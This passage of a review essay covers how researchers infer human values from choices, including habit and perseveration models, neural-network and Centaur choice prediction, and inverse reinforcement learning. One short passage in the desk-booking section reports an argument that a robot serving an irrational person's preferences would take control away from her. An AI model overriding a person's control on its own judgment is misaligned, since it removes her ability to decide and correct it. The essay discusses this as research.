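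Value-learning models predicted that people would keep avoiding their past errors. Stopping the slow process from learning from failures didn't correct this prediction, because working memory still led the simulated players to avoid those errors. To match the data, the slow process had to make them more likely to repeat those errors. The best-fitting model therefore strengthens the link between a picture and the key just pressed, whether the key was right or wrong. Mathematically, this is a choice trace kept separately for each picture.

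Such a trace can't identify the correct key by itself, but when the person uses working memory to find that key, she presses it more often and its trace grows. In Collins's simulations of a two-option bandit task, the trace alone performed at chance. When working memory supplied half the weight in each choice, the trace came to resemble the preferences of a value learner. A standard model fitted to such a person's choices could return a plausible Q for every option, even though her slow learning process had never stored an estimate of reward.

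The result still leaves a role for values in learning. Working memory in the model distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. The winning version for the main task also allows a smaller update after an error, so the slow trace can carry some information about reward. A model with all three processes (working memory, value learning and habit) could also reproduce the pattern of errors, although it fitted worse than the model without value learning. Collins accepts that value learning might contribute more in other tasks, and that untested forms of it might explain the errors.

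Collins found that the same combination did best when feedback was sometimes misleading, but that dataset had only 34 people. Collins also notes that when participants take a later test in which working memory can't help, their choices fit standard value learning. *Dual process impairments in reinforcement learning and working memory systems* reports that models in which value learning and working memory operate independently fail to capture choices in such a test, so how the two interact may also matter. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (2026) found that people assigned value to features of their actions that did not predict reward, even though they had explicit instructions and doing so reduced their earnings. The tendency was stronger in people with less working memory. This suggests that some value learning happens automatically, at least in that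 task.

### Why people repeat themselves

Over a century ago, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that people repeat actions that brought rewards (the law of effect) and that they also repeat past actions regardless of reward (the law of exercise), as *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* recounts. The common view that habits come from past reward follows the law of effect. In this view, as *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes it, a person acts on a stored estimate of how much reward an action has brought, without considering her current needs.

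Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig developed the alternative in a theory they call habits without values. Habits grow with repetition alone, while a separate, goal-directed process evaluates outcomes. That process usually picks good actions, so the resulting habits are usually good. They become harmful when circumstances change and the old action no longer leads to good outcomes. Collins presents the slow process in the key-pressing task as an extension of this theory, with a separate habit for each picture.

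Gershman's explanation also underlies Lai and Gershman's work on policy compression, in which limiting mental effort adds a pull towards a person's most common action. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and it is complex if the person's actions depend heavily on the situation. Suppose 80% of cards are red and 20% are green, and the woman earns a point for answering A to red and B to green. Matching every answer to the card takes 0.72 bits of information per card. Always answering A takes none and is still right 80% of the time. If she wants both to earn points and to save effort, her best policy lies between these two.

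With β = 2, the best compromise is for her to answer A on 89% of all cards. On green cards she answers A 53% of the time, even though she knows that B is worth a point and A is worth nothing. Without the pull towards her common answer, she would answer A on only 12% of green cards. An analyst who looked only at the green cards would conclude that she slightly prefers A.

The theories predict different patterns of repetition. If habits grow from repetition, a person should develop one even when she faces the same pair of options on every round. If she repeats choices to save the effort of tailoring her actions to the situation, known as policy compression, her tendency to repeat should depend on how much the situation varies and how hard it is to track. Collins's models with policy compression could not reproduce the errors with six pictures. This is evidence against compression as the full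 explanation for this task, but not against it as one source of repetition.

The ideas may also be compatible. In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) simulated an agent with a flexible decision system and a simpler one that learns to predict what the flexible system will do. They trained the agent to navigate to whichever of two goals a cue indicated, and the cue indicated one goal more often than the other. When they removed the flexible system, the agent ignored the cue and always went to the more frequent goal. The pressure to keep behaviour simple had produced a preference for frequent actions.

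Whether repeating choices increases reward depends on the rest of the decision process. In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, simulated mice earned the most when they perseverated about as strongly as the real ones. But they would have earned more by giving past rewards more weight and averaging them over a longer period, and perseveration would then have brought no further benefit. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* suggests that people may also repeat a choice to avoid uncertainty.

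Whether researchers should leave the perseveration term out of their estimate of someone's values depends on which of these explanations is correct. If people repeat choices to save effort, or out of a habit that doesn't reflect what they value, researchers are right to leave it out. If choosing an option makes a person like it more, leaving the term out removes part of a real preference.

### Does choosing change what people want?

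Psychologists have long used the free-choice paradigm to test whether choosing changes people's preferences. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to go up and the rejected item's rating tends to go down, which seems to show that choosing changed their preferences.

Chen and Risen pointed out in 2010 that this pattern can appear when preferences stay the same. Suppose a man rates two music CDs at 50 each, but his ratings are imprecise and his lasting liking is 54 for one and 46 for the other. He will probably choose the first, and his second ratings will on average be 54 and 46. The gap has grown by 8 points, though his liking has not changed. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains that if someone picks two equally rated items at random, each is equally likely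 to get the higher second rating. The researcher learns from the choice which item the person already liked more. One solution is to have some participants give both ratings before they choose. Any spread in their ratings must come from selection, because they had not yet chosen when they gave them.

In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) looked for changes in value during a series of choices. They reanalysed data from 30 people who had stated what they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from $0 to $3, and then made 210 choices between pairs. People chose the snack with the higher stated price only 64% of the time. For all but four participants, values fitted to their other choices predicted a given choice better than the stated prices did. So when fitted values disagree with ratings such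 as these prices, the ratings may predict the person's choices less well.

Preferences also shifted during the session. When the same pair appeared twice, people were more likely to make the same choice if the two appearances were close together. The researchers modelled this by adding a fixed amount to a snack's value each time a person chose it and subtracting the same amount each time they rejected it. The best-fitting amount averaged $0.18 per choice, which is large on a three-dollar scale.

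To address Chen and Risen's argument, Zylberberg and colleagues ran the procedure on the choices in their true order and in reverse. If the snacks had fixed values that the prices measured badly, the procedure should fit equally well in both orders. It fitted better in the true order (p < 0.0001), which counts against fixed values. The same difference appeared in a second dataset but not in a third, whose participants had alternated between choosing the snack they liked more and the one they liked less. The researchers suspect this alternation affected valuation in ways their procedure doesn't capture.

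Perseveration could still explain the result of the order test, because adding 18 cents to a snack's value whenever a person chooses it has the same effect on later choices as a choice trace that never fades. The revised values also predicted response times better than the stated prices did, but repetition may speed up responses without raising value. In the experiment by Nebe and colleagues, people responded faster when they picked shapes they had often picked before, but they did not rate those shapes higher. Brain activity gives somewhat better support for a change in value. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that tracks how much people value things, followed the revised values even after the analysis accounted for the stated prices.

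Even if values did change, the act of choosing may not have changed them. Zylberberg and colleagues propose that people construct a snack's value while they deliberate, drawing on whatever is on their mind. Someone who notices a craving for salt will favour crisps, and the craving may last for several more choices. In their model, a snack's value drifts during deliberation and resumes from where it stopped when the snack next appears. Choices simulated from this model showed the same apparent gain in value from being chosen and the same advantage for the true order.

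On this account, a model with fixed values and a perseveration term would treat a passing craving as a habit. That may be right for estimating the woman's lasting tastes, but it would be a mistake when deciding what to serve her in the next few minutes.

### The same person in a different task

A person's fitted values depend on the learning rate and the model's other parameters, so it matters whether those parameters describe her or only her behaviour in one task. Nebe and colleagues compared their two new tasks with four established measures of habit and found almost no relation between them. The strongest correlation between any two choice measures was −0.09. None of the measures showed the expected positive relation with questionnaires about everyday habits. Unreliable measurement could explain part of this, since the participants did not repeat the tasks.

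The comparison of three learning tasks by Eckstein and colleagues shows how far the estimates can move. In one task, participants had to notice when the better of two boxes changed. In another, they learned which of two flowers each butterfly preferred, from feedback that was often misleading. The third was the key-pressing task that Collins later reanalysed. The average estimates were:

| Task | Learning rate after good outcomes | Learning rate after bad outcomes |
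|---|---|---|
| Changing boxes | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Butterflies | 0.22 | Fixed at 0 |
| Key pressing | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The parameters differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task. Some of this is sensible adaptation, because a person who wants to notice a switch quickly should give recent outcomes more weight. The models also differ between tasks. In the key-pressing model, a working-memory component accounts for much of the fast learning, and the learning rates describe the slow process that Collins argues is a habit. Parameters with the same name may therefore describe different processes in different models.

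How people ranked relative to one another was somewhat more consistent across tasks. After the researchers controlled for age, decision noise in the butterfly task predicted decision noise in each of the other two, and the same was true of learning rates after good outcomes. Neither parameter carried over between the changing boxes and key pressing, the two least similar tasks. To test whether estimation error could explain the differences between tasks, the researchers simulated people who used identical parameters in all three and fitted the models to their choices. Every parameter then predicted the same parameter in the other tasks, and most of the correlations were higher than in the real data, so estimation error alone can't explain the differences.

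In the task with changing boxes, learning rates after bad outcomes fell during childhood and were lowest at around 13 to 15. In the key-pressing task, the same participants' rates rose from childhood into early adulthood. The choice of task therefore determines whether young teenagers appear to learn less or more from bad outcomes than children do.

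## Does a model that predicts choices better recover values better?

The fitted values described so far depend on equations that a researcher wrote in advance. The alternative is to train a neural network to predict each choice from the rounds before it. A recurrent network updates an internal state after each round, and this list of numbers replaces Q and C. A language model can also predict choices after further training (fine-tuning) on written transcripts of experiments. These flexible models usually predict choices better than learning models do, but they may not recover the person's values (here, learned expectations of reward) any better.

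These networks predict well partly because past choices contain information about the rewards. If a participant has chosen option A for ten rounds, A has probably been paying well, so a network can predict the next choice without any record of the payouts. Past choices also reveal stable habits. Suppose half the participants repeat their last choice 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, whatever the rewards. A model with one perseveration weight for everyone gives each repeat a probability of 60%. But people in the first group are 243 times as likely to repeat five times in a row, so after five repeats a network can put the chance of a sixth at about 90%.

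Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, trained several kinds of network on data from 1,392 people who did the Horizon task, in which players have one free choice in short games and six in long ones. Without participant identity as an input, the networks predicted 81.1% of first free choices in short games and 73.1% in long ones, about the same as a simple logistic model (80.7% and 73.2%). Adding participant identity raised the networks' accuracy to 81.9% and 75.9%.

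Their results also provide evidence on whether random exploration is random. If people's choices in long games followed a rule that the simple model lacks, a flexible network should learn the rule and narrow the gap between long and short games. The gap was 6 points, the same as when the researchers fitted the simple model to each person separately. Luo and colleagues conclude that random exploration is substantially random. This counts against hidden rules based on the recorded rewards and choices, but the effect of a passing thought that the data don't capture would still look like noise.

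### A test with known answers

With human data, nobody knows the true process behind the choices, so it is hard to check whether a network has recovered it. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, therefore used simulated players. Each player made 200 choices among four options with drifting payouts. On 90% of rounds the player took the option with the highest score, and on the rest picked at random. Each option's score combined its learned value, weighted by w, with a bonus or penalty if it had just been chosen, weighted by 1 − w. At w = 1, the players learned from rewards and had no built-in tendency to repeat or switch.

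Xie trained three networks on these choices: a small recurrent network (GRU), a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and a fine-tuned version of Meta's language model LLaMA. Each prediction's score, in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. Lower scores are better, and each extra nat means the probability was 2.7 times lower. Guessing at random among four options scores 1.386 nats per choice.

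At w = 1, LLaMA scored 0.392 nats when Xie trained it with the rewards and 0.475 without them, which correspond to typical probabilities of 68% and 62% for the actual choice. Apart from random picks, the players' choices depended entirely on rewards, yet the network trained without reward data predicted them almost as well. All three networks trained without rewards also did better than four simple rules, such as always giving a repeated choice the same probability.

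Xie then took the networks trained with rewards and, without retraining them, replaced each player's past rewards with another player's, leaving the past choices unchanged. At w = 1, this lowered the log-probability that the true process gave to the actual choice by 2.067 nats per choice, which is a factor of about 8 in probability. The same replacement lowered it by 0.458 nats for the GRU, 0.194 for LLaMA and 0.084 for the Transformer, or factors of about 1.6, 1.2 and 1.1. A researcher who judged the importance of rewards from the networks would have greatly underestimated it.

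The networks probably changed so little because the original choices were still in the record. If a player has chosen A ten times in a row, the run predicts another A, even when the substituted rewards make A look like a poor choice. The gap in nats also depends partly on how decisive the players were. The true process gives only 2.5% probability to each option other than the most likely one, so each time the new rewards changed which option was most likely, they usually added a lot to the gap.

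Xie's second measure is less sensitive to this. It compares how much each option's probability changed in the model with how much it changed in the true process, and 0 means that the changes were identical. The comparison includes a simple learning model with one learning rate and one β for all players:

| Model | Score with original rewards (nats) | Error in response to new rewards |
|---|---|---|
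| True process | 0.356 | 0 |
| LLaMA | 0.392 | 0.539 |
| GRU | 0.412 | 0.501 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.592 |
| Simple learning model | 0.556 | 0.407 |

The simple model predicted choices worst but responded most accurately. A rough calculation from Xie's figures puts the error of a model that ignored rewards completely at about 0.57, so the Transformer did no better than such a model and LLaMA did only slightly better.

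This reversal did not occur in Xie's second task, where players searched a grid in which neighbouring squares gave similar rewards. LLaMA did better than the simple model on both prediction and response, probably in part because the simple model could not generalise from one square to the next. All three networks still reacted less than the true process, which lost 1.504 nats compared with 0.715 for LLaMA. A flexible model can therefore respond more accurately than a simple one, but a good prediction score does not guarantee that it responds correctly.

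A model with the right equations did much better. Xie fitted the true type of model to each player's first 150 rounds, and its response stayed close to that of the true process, even though a related check found that at least 85% of players had several parameter settings that fitted equally well. Having the right structure seems to matter more than identifying every parameter when predicting how a player reacts to rewards, but researchers don't know the right structure for real people.

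Xie's result means we can't infer that people relied little on rewards just because a network predicts their choices almost as well without rewards. We also can't infer that they relied on rewards heavily, because the simulated players followed rules that Xie chose. Replacing rewards in a record also differs from changing the rewards a person receives, which would change her later choices too.

### Centaur

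The same concern applies to Centaur, a much larger model. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. For people outside the training data, its negative log-likelihood averaged 0.44 nats per choice, against 0.56 for specialised cognitive models. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, while the cognitive models gave it 57%.

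Centaur also predicted choices in types of experiment that were absent from its training data, and its uncertainty about a choice predicted how long people took to respond. Binz and colleagues also had it play whole games by itself, with its own earlier choices as input. In the Horizon task, it earned about as much as people did and showed a similar amount of directed exploration.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) disputes this last kind of evidence. It reports that Centaur predicts well but struggles to reproduce the horizon effect when it generates its own choices, and that in some runs it doesn't adapt at all after the better option changes. A model can fail this way if it has learned to continue a person's pattern of choices, because there is no human pattern to continue when it generates its own. The two studies used different measures in the Horizon task, which may explain part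 of the disagreement.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, raised the concern that Centaur relies on choice history. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes a January 2026 study that also argues Centaur learned statistical shortcuts instead of using the meaning of the questions. Xie's later experiments show that a fine-tuned LLaMA can predict well while responding weakly to rewards. But those experiments used simulated players and did not test Centaur, so they don't show how much Centaur relies on choice history.

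Psychologists designed the two-step task to detect whether people plan ahead. Centaur predicts human choices in this task well, but *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that the model has no explicit mechanism for working out where a first choice leads. Centaur might have learned to do this implicitly, but we can't tell from its prediction score.

### Flexible models that researchers can inspect

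Some researchers limit a network's structure so that they can see what it has learned. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026), Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues started from a learning model with separate modules for rewards and for past choices, whose outputs are added together. They then replaced the fixed equations with small networks and gave these more and more information. The data came from 862 people choosing among four options with drifting payouts:

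| Model | What its modules can use | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best learning model | Fixed equations | 60.6% |
| First hybrid | Any rule based on the same information | 60.8% |
| Second hybrid | Values and choice tendencies for all four options | 65.4% |
| Third hybrid | Separate memories of past rewards and past choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | Everything together | 68.3% |

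More flexible equations alone hardly improved prediction, but adding memory brought it level with the unrestricted network. The third hybrid predicted choices as well as that network even though its reward module had no access to which options the person had chosen, so separating reward from repetition did not make predictions worse.

Eckstein and colleagues then fed the reward module different rewards and recorded the values it produced. Higher rewards gave higher values, but the option's old value had no effect. Instead, the memory controlled how strongly the new value depended on the size of the reward. This reward sensitivity also predicted people's response times, which the researchers had not used in training. When the third hybrid performed the task by itself, its average run of identical choices was 7.5 rounds, close to the human average of 6.9, while the first hybrid averaged 4.5.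 The third hybrid still cycled through all four options less often than people did. The researchers also recovered its main features from simulated data.

These checks are stronger evidence than the prediction score, but they leave two problems. First, one model describes everyone, so its memory may partly identify what kind of person is choosing. In an earlier study, *Predictive and Interpretable*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2023) noted that inattentive participants could explain why low values in one of their networks hardly rose after a good reward. The second problem is the missing zero. Because the model adds the two modules' outputs, a constant liking for whatever the person chose could end up in either module, and predicting choices well would not show which one it belongs in.

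A different approach is to make the whole network very small. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used networks that often had only one to four units. These networks predicted individual behaviour better than classical models across eight human and animal datasets. Where a person had made only a few hundred choices, the researchers first drew on data from many participants.

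A network with one unit has a single number as its state, so a researcher can plot how each combination of choice and reward changes that number. A fixed learning rate with forgetting gives straight lines, while a curve means the learning rate depends on the current state. Ji-An and colleagues found such state-dependent learning rates, and also found rewards that made the subject more indifferent between the options. However, a single number can still combine value with perseveration, so inspecting it doesn't by itself separate them.

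### Learning rules discovered by AI

*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search for learning rules written as computer programs. The system repeatedly rewrote programs, favouring those that predicted choices best, then looked for simpler versions that still predicted well. On human bandit data, the programs selected only for prediction gave the actual choice a typical probability 5.8 percentage points higher than the best handcrafted model did, and 0.9 points lower than a recurrent network did. These programs were too long and repetitive to interpret easily, but the simplified versions were readable.

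The researchers removed parts of these programs one at a time and found that gradual learning about the chosen option was unnecessary. A simpler rule replaces that option's value with the latest reward, much as working memory might. The values of the other options drift towards the recent average reward.

Suppose A pays 80 points and then 50. With α = 0.5 and a starting value of 50, the standard rule gives A a value of 57.5, or 42.5 if the first payout had been 20. Under overwriting, A is worth 50 either way, and the first payout affects only the other options, which gain more from 80 than from 20. So under overwriting, a good payout two rounds ago should make the person more likely to leave A, whereas the standard rule predicts the opposite.

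Kasenberg and colleagues checked this prediction with a regression on the human choices. The latest reward made people more likely to repeat a choice, while rewards from the same option two to ten rounds earlier made them more likely to switch. Eckstein and colleagues had found a similar pattern, in which people preferred options whose payouts had just risen. The two teams overlap and probably used the same data, so their findings are not independent.

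Two of the programs also contained an unusual form of perseveration, in which a single choice of another option could erase the tendency to repeat. In a standard choice trace, a longer run of one option leaves a stronger pull to return to it after one switch. In the human data, the chance of returning rose with run length up to about five choices and then fell. Simulated choices from a program that combined the main discoveries showed the same rise and fall, while in those from the handcrafted model the chance of returning kept rising.

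Kasenberg and colleagues describe the programs as candidate hypotheses, which may not match what the brain does. Their checks on human choices reused the dataset from which the programs were derived, so a new experiment would be a stronger test. If overwriting is right, the standard model is wrong about more than the size of people's values. After payouts of 80 and then 50, its estimate of A's value is still raised by the 80, which the person no longer counts in A's favour.

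## What happens when a machine infers rewards from imperfect behaviour?

Barnes and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to 110 million Google Maps trips to infer a reward function describing how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommending routes based on these rewards improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. This is the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of.

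A driver may take the coast road because she likes the view, because she took it yesterday, or because she wrongly expects traffic on the motorway. An IRL program therefore has two unknowns, her reward function R and her decision process p. R assigns a number to each action in each situation, and is what "value" means here. p turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes her habits, errors and limits of foresight.

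### Opposite goals with the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour can't determine R if p could be anything. Suppose the driver takes the coast road every day. Three very different agents would do the same:

| Agent | Reward for coast road | Reward for motorway | Decision process |
|---|---|---|---|
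| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the road with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the road with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes the coast road whatever the rewards |

The same construction works for any behaviour, however complicated. For the rational agent, we give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The indifferent agent's decision process ignores rewards, so its behaviour would be the same under any reward function, and observing that behaviour therefore can't rule any of them out.

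A less artificial example from the paper involves a poker player, Alice, whose hand could be beaten by only one, unlikely hand. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win the money and think that Bob probably doesn't have the winning hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he does have it. These two possible reward functions are exact opposites, but both explain the call.

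A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then argue as follows:

1. Applying p to R gives the person's behaviour. A program for any pair that fits therefore becomes a program for the behaviour once we add a few lines, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
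2. Each of the three agents in the table needs only a program for the behaviour and a few more lines. All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. A sensible account of a person has to include more. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for things, and the account must specify by how much, for chocolate and for wine separately.
4. Such an account also depends on judgements about what counts as a mistake. People disagree about these judgements, and the same person may change her mind, so they add information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

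The last two steps support the conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the three agents. Armstrong and Mindermann don't claim to prove it. But choosing an account by its simplicity would fail even if the conjecture were wrong. We can reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible pair and have the decision process reverse the signs back before using them. The new pair predicts the same behaviour and is only slightly longer, yet a machine that acted on its rewards would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

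Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Program length depends on the programming language. The right pair could be the shortest in a suitable language, but we would need to know the right pair to choose that language. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting both running time and length makes no real difference.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the machine is already given what the person would do in every situation, so more data about the person's behaviour wouldn't help. Every reward function is possible because the theorem places no restrictions on p.

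If we know the form of p, we can rule out most of these alternatives. Suppose the driver takes the coast road on 69% of days, and we assume she follows the softmax rule with a positive β. This excludes the anti-rational agent, which would need a negative β, and the indifferent agent, which would have β = 0 and take the coast road on 50% of days. She must therefore prefer the coast road, although the scale of her preference remains unknown, as in the earlier examples.

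But the data can't show that β is positive, so this has to be assumed. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they determine which behaviour counts as a mistake. They point out that people often agree about what others want, so people must already share such assumptions.

The models in earlier sections fall between these extremes. They fix the form of p but leave φ, the lapse rate and other parameters free. Each free parameter allows p to explain more of the behaviour, and so makes R less certain.

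### A habit or a cost of switching

Perseveration could be part of either p or R. Suppose a woman in a shared office chooses between two desks each morning. Desk A is worth 1 point a day more to her than desk B, and her β is 0.5 per point. After a day at A she chooses A 88% of the time, and after a day at B she switches to A 27% of the time. These are the rates from the earlier example with d = 0.5 and φ = 1.5.

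One explanation is that she has a habit, which is part of p and adds 1.5 to the log-odds of staying where she is. Another is that moving her things is a nuisance, which is part of R as a penalty of 3 points. If she thinks only about today, this penalty lowers the log-odds of moving by 0.5 × 3, which is also 1.5. The two explanations then predict the same choices every day, so no amount of this kind of data could separate them.

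Planning ahead can separate them, because a person who plans will weigh the cost of moving once against many days at the better desk. Suppose she is at desk B and knows how many days she has left in the office. She compares today's options on the assumption that she will choose the best action on every later day. Her chance of moving to A is then:

| Days left | Habit | Cost of moving |
|---|---|---|
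| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 27% | 38% |
| 3 | 27% | 50% |
| 4 or more | 27% | 62% |

If she has a habit, she loses no points by moving and expects to be free to move tomorrow as well, so staying today loses her only 1 point, however many days remain. If she loses 3 points by moving, then moving isn't worthwhile with one day left, and she breaks even with three. With four or more days left, she will want to move at some point, and waiting until tomorrow loses her a point because she would still lose the 3 points when she moved.

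An announced change gives a simpler test. Suppose the two desks are equally good, she is at A, and the office announces that A will close tomorrow. Before the announcement, she has an 82% chance of staying under either explanation. Afterwards, the chance is still 82% if she stays out of habit. If she stays because moving is a real nuisance, the chance falls to 50%, since she has to move today or tomorrow anyway.

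These tests work only if she plans the way we assume. If moving takes real effort but she plans only one day ahead, she will look like someone with a habit. If she has a habit and knows it, she might move early to avoid getting stuck at the worse desk, which would look like a response to the effort of moving.

The difference matters if a machine books her desk. With two days left, moving her from B to A gains her 2 points if she stays at B out of habit, but loses her 1 point if switching has a real cost for her. With 20 days left, moving her is right in both cases. If the better desk changes every day, a machine that mistakes a real cost for a habit will move her daily, for a net loss of 2 points each time.

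Treating repetition as a mistake also gives a machine a reason to overrule the person. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. Taking control could do a lot of harm if the machine has wrongly classed a real preference as a habit.

### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

No model of human decisions is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in p leads to a small error in R. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this for three common assumptions about people: that they act optimally, that they follow the softmax rule, or that they maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their actions. Skalse and Abate derived exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each assumption before the inferred reward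 goes wrong.

All three assumptions tolerate some kinds of error. But even a mild error in the discount factor, which sets how much a person cares about later rewards, can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a woman's discount factor is 0.97, so that each step of delay reduces a reward's worth by 3%. A reward of 100 that arrives after 50 steps is worth 22 to her now. A program that wrongly assumes a factor of 0.99 will infer from her choices that the reward is 36 instead of 100, or 13 if the delay is 100 steps.

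Misjudging what people expect their actions to lead to can be just as harmful. If a driver wrongly believes that a bridge is often closed, she will avoid it. A program that assumes she knows the bridge is usually open will infer that she dislikes it.

The results also depend on where the machine will use the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate show that when several reward functions fit the same behaviour, this causes no problem if the machine stays in the environment where it learned them. In a new environment, those reward functions may lead to different actions, and nothing guarantees that the machine will choose well. This limits IRL's usefulness, since people usually infer a reward function instead of copying behaviour so that the machine can act in new situations.

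Hong and colleagues had asked a similar question in 2023. Skalse and Abate object to that work's use of the straight-line distance between two reward functions to measure errors. If A is worth 0.01 more than B under one function and 0.01 less under another, the two functions are very close by this measure but lead to opposite choices. Doubling every reward gives a function that may be far from the original but leads to the same choices.

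Many of Hong and colleagues' results also assume strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the fit to the data gets worse at a guaranteed rate as we move away from the best estimate. Skalse and Abate note that Hong and colleagues leave open whether this usually holds. The assumption can easily fail in a softmax model when one option is much better than the other. Suppose a person lapses on 2% of choices and the program ignores this. If the true log-odds are 0.5, the program infers 0.49. If they are 8, it infers only 4.6, because log-odds of 5 and 8 predict almost the same choices, so a few lapses can change the estimate a lot.

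### Biases that reveal more about rewards

A machine can sometimes learn more from a person who makes mistakes than from one who doesn't. Someone who never makes mistakes picks A every time, whether it is 1 point better than B or 5. With β = 0.5, a noisy chooser picks A 62% of the time when it is 1 point better and 92% of the time when it is 5 points better, so how often she errs shows how strongly she prefers A.

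Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this idea with simulated people. A rational planner calculates the value of a situation as the immediate reward from the best available action plus the discounted value of what follows. Chan and colleagues changed one part of this calculation at a time, for example by adding noise to the choice of action, making good outcomes seem more likely than they were, or shortening the planning horizon.

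They then generated behaviour in 20 small random environments and calculated how much probability a program should give to the true reward function out of 64 candidates. The program was given the simulated person's exact bias. For every bias tested except a distorted perception of gains and losses, the program learned more at some strength of the bias than it did from a rational person. They picked the best strength for each bias, so the result shows that biases can help, but not that real people's biases usually do.

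Their driving example shows how short-sightedness can help a machine infer rewards. A driver who plans well behaves the same way whether or not she likes speed, because overtaking wouldn't be worthwhile. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if she likes speed, so her behaviour reveals her preference.

These benefits depend on using the right model. When the program treated a systematic bias as random noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. Modelling the right type of bias with the wrong strength still worked better than assuming noise. This is encouraging for models with a choice trace, since researchers rarely know φ exactly. But perseveration probably isn't one of the helpful biases, because in the earlier example, strong perseveration made the estimate of the value difference less precise even with a correct model.

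### Learning the decision process from data

Instead of assuming a bias, a program could try to learn p as well as R. The theorem rules this out if the program learns both from the same behaviour without further assumptions. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn them in two separate steps. Skalse and Abate report that Shah's team concluded this approach had significant practical problems.

Armstrong and Mindermann mention two assumptions that could make the inference work. The program can start from a softmax model and look for a decision process close to it. Or it can first learn p by watching people in tasks where it knows their rewards, then use that p in tasks where it doesn't. The second method requires people to decide in the same way in both kinds of task. Eckstein and colleagues found that learning rates differed more between tasks than between people, which suggests that people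 often don't.

Newer studies infer one part of p at a time. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, infer how far ahead people plan while they play. They trained several simulated planners on one shared reward function, with each planner counting rewards over a different number of steps. Another network then learned how to mix these planners in each situation. The data came from 52 people guiding a figure across a road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway.

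On new episodes, the model's most probable action matched the player's in 64.7% of cases in the first task and 71.8% in the second, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited planning. Yet the model's inferred reward function was consistent with the standard method's. The gain came mainly from a better account of how people plan, and is little evidence that the model learned more about what they want. The model also has no separate term for repetition, so any tendency to keep pressing the same key may affect the inferred reward or planning depth.

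### People who are still learning what they like

Most IRL methods assume that a person already knows what she wants. But someone who has just joined a film service may try several genres before she finds that she prefers thrillers. Suppose she picks thrillers on half of her first 50 evenings and on 90% of evenings after that. Once her preference has settled, her log-odds of picking a thriller are 2.2. A program that pools all her choices will estimate them at 0.85 after 100 evenings and 1.99 after 1,000.

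The program could drop the early choices, but it has no record of when she stopped learning. In the bandit tasks of earlier sections, researchers could model the learning because they saw every reward. A film service, by contrast, logs which films she picks but not how much she enjoys them.

In 2019, Chan and colleagues studied a simple version of this problem called the assistive bandit, in which a robot helps a person who is still learning which option is best. They assumed that the person was either noisily optimal or always took the option that had looked best so far. Their results are about how well the robot can help, and the robot doesn't explicitly estimate the person's rewards.

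In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer who sees only a learner's actions can infer about the rewards, including in tasks where actions affect later situations. The answer depends on how the learner improves.

The first kind of learner has "no regret", which means that her average loss per round, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. If her total loss is 10 points after 100 rounds and 100 points after 10,000, her average loss has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01. The observer can guess that her best action is the last one she took. Over time, the observer loses hardly more through these guesses than the learner loses through her own mistakes.

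But no method is guaranteed to find out how much better that action is. Once she has settled on thrillers, she will pick them every time, whether she likes documentaries almost as much or can't stand them. The researchers prove that watching her for longer may never reduce the observer's error in estimating the sizes of the rewards.

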